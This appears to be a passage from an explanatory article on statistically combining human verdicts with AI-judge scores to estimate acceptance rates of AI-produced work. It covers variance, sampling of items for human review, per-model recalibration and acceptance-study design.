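The researcher has to estimate the weight from the sample, but an imprecise estimate does little harm. With a weight of 0.2 or 0.7, the variance would still be only about 0.056.

The overlap between human and judge acceptances matters more. People accepted 20 of Opus 4.8's projects and the judge accepted about 45, but the Center for AI Safety published only the two rates, so we don't know how many of the 20 the judge also accepted. If it accepted only 12 of them, the best weight would be 0.23 and the variance 0.069, only slightly lower than with human judgments alone. The plain correction would have a variance of 0.16, about twice that of human judgments alone.

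The estimate's precision also depends on the assumption that the judge has scored very many projects. If it had scored only 240 separate projects, that alone would add a standard error of about 2.5 points to the plain correction, according to the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). This doesn't apply if the aim is only to find the acceptance rate on those 240 projects, because the judge's average over them is known exactly.

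### How much human work a judge can save

The share of human judgments that the weighted method saves is the square of the correlation between the human and automated judge's verdicts. In the Opus 4.8 example, the correlation is at most 0.63, so the method saves at most 39% of human judgments. Halving the human work requires a correlation of 0.71.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an automated judge no more accurate than the model it judges can't cut the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. This applies to any unbiased correction of yes-or-no scores. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit is therefore most likely to apply to the newest models, which people most want to test.

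A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a useful judge either. If the judge accepted all 20 projects that people did, it would have agreed with them on 89.5% of the work. But every disagreement would have been over work that the judge accepted and people rejected, so its acceptance rate was more than twice the human one. Dorner and colleagues show that biases like this can also change the ranking of models. A judge that grades against its own answers will penalise a better model whenever that model is right and the judge is wrong.

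### Which items people should judge

The correction works only if the researcher knows each item's chance of reaching a human reviewer. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which people had rated every AI response, so the true average was known. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled. The resulting error persisted as the samples grew, and the confidence intervals contained the true average far less often than they should have. A company that mainly reviews conversations with complaints would have the same problem, and an AI judge wouldn't fix it.

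Projects don't all need the same chance of being selected for human judgment. For Opus 4.8, people could judge all 45 projects that the AI judge accepted and a random 40 of the 195 that it rejected. Each human acceptance among those 40 would represent about five projects (195 / 40) and raise the estimated acceptance rate by two percentage points. With three evaluators per project, this would take about 48 hours, instead of 137 for all 240 projects. The estimate would be less certain, because even if people accepted none of the 40, the 195 could still include about 12 projects they would accept.

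Results for separate types of work are harder to estimate. The Remote Labor Index, for example, has only about ten projects in each of its 23 categories. Kawano and colleagues' method moves each category's corrected estimate towards what the other categories predict, with the largest shifts where there are the fewest human verdicts. In tests on a benchmark and on human-graded conversations with deployed AI systems, it improved on estimates that treated each category separately. The method can mislead when a category really is unusual.

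Companies can also use these corrections on live products. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with many AI labels to measure how well a system ranks documents for a query. It tests the method on a public benchmark and in a comparison of two versions of a live system.

### Why each new model needs new human verdicts

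The Center for AI Safety had calibrated its judge to match the human acceptance rate on older systems, so the average correction for those systems was close to zero. Applying that correction to Opus 4.8 would have left the estimate near 19%.

Using the correction from GPT-5.5 would have worked better. The human rate for that model was 11.7 points below the judge's, and subtracting this from 18.8% gives 7.1%, fairly close to the true 8.33%. But without human verdicts on Opus 4.8, nobody could have known which of the two corrections to trust.

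Reusing an old weight is less risky than reusing an old correction, because a poor weight makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people judge a fresh random sample of the new model's work.

Changing the judge's prompt also calls for new human verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples given to an AI judge while keeping the answers it judged the same. When most of the examples showed acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. When the same proportion showed rejections, the judge stayed close to the human consensus.

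### Choices in designing an acceptance study

Reviewers shouldn't know which work came from an AI, but this is hard to achieve. GDPval, for example, removed model names from filenames but left each model's writing style unchanged. Asking reviewers to guess the source after each verdict would show how well the blinding worked.

Having reviewers also judge human reference work shows how strict they are, but METR's 47 human patches gave only a rough estimate of this. At an acceptance rate of 68%, a margin of error of five points would require about 335 patches. Adding some work with known faults would show how often reviewers accept bad work, which METR's study couldn't measure.

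Researchers need two independent verdicts on some items to measure consistency, but they usually don't need to repeat every judgment to estimate an overall rate. On the Remote Labor Index, one verdict per project and a second on 60 of them would take 57 hours, but the results for individual projects would be less reliable than a majority vote.

Researchers should fix the standard for acceptance before reviewers see the work to be scored. If researchers change it after seeing the results, they can end up choosing a standard that produces the acceptance rate they expected. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions until evaluators agreed on at least 85% of a random subset. Revisions like these should be made in a pilot, and the final agreement should be measured on new items.

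Letting the AI revise rejected patches once would make the test more like ordinary work. In METR's March study, this would have required about 160 more reviews, one for each passing AI patch that maintainers had rejected. Because the reviewer's comments would help the AI improve its patch, the study should count the time spent writing them and report acceptance before and after revision. METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and humans take to reach a finished patch.

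Reviewers should also record every reason for a refusal, rather than only the main one. Researchers could then work out how many patches would have passed if style hadn't counted, without hiring the reviewers again. With only the main reason, they can't tell whether a patch refused for style also had a bug.

Finally, a study should report the pass rate and the acceptance rate for the same items, with dates and model names. It should also report how many items were accepted by both the reviewer and the automated check, by the reviewer only, by the check only, and by neither. Other researchers can use these four counts to calculate kappa, the check's error rates against human verdicts, and the best weight for the automated score. Without these counts for Opus 4.8, the calculations above relied on the assumption that the judge accepted everything that people accepted.
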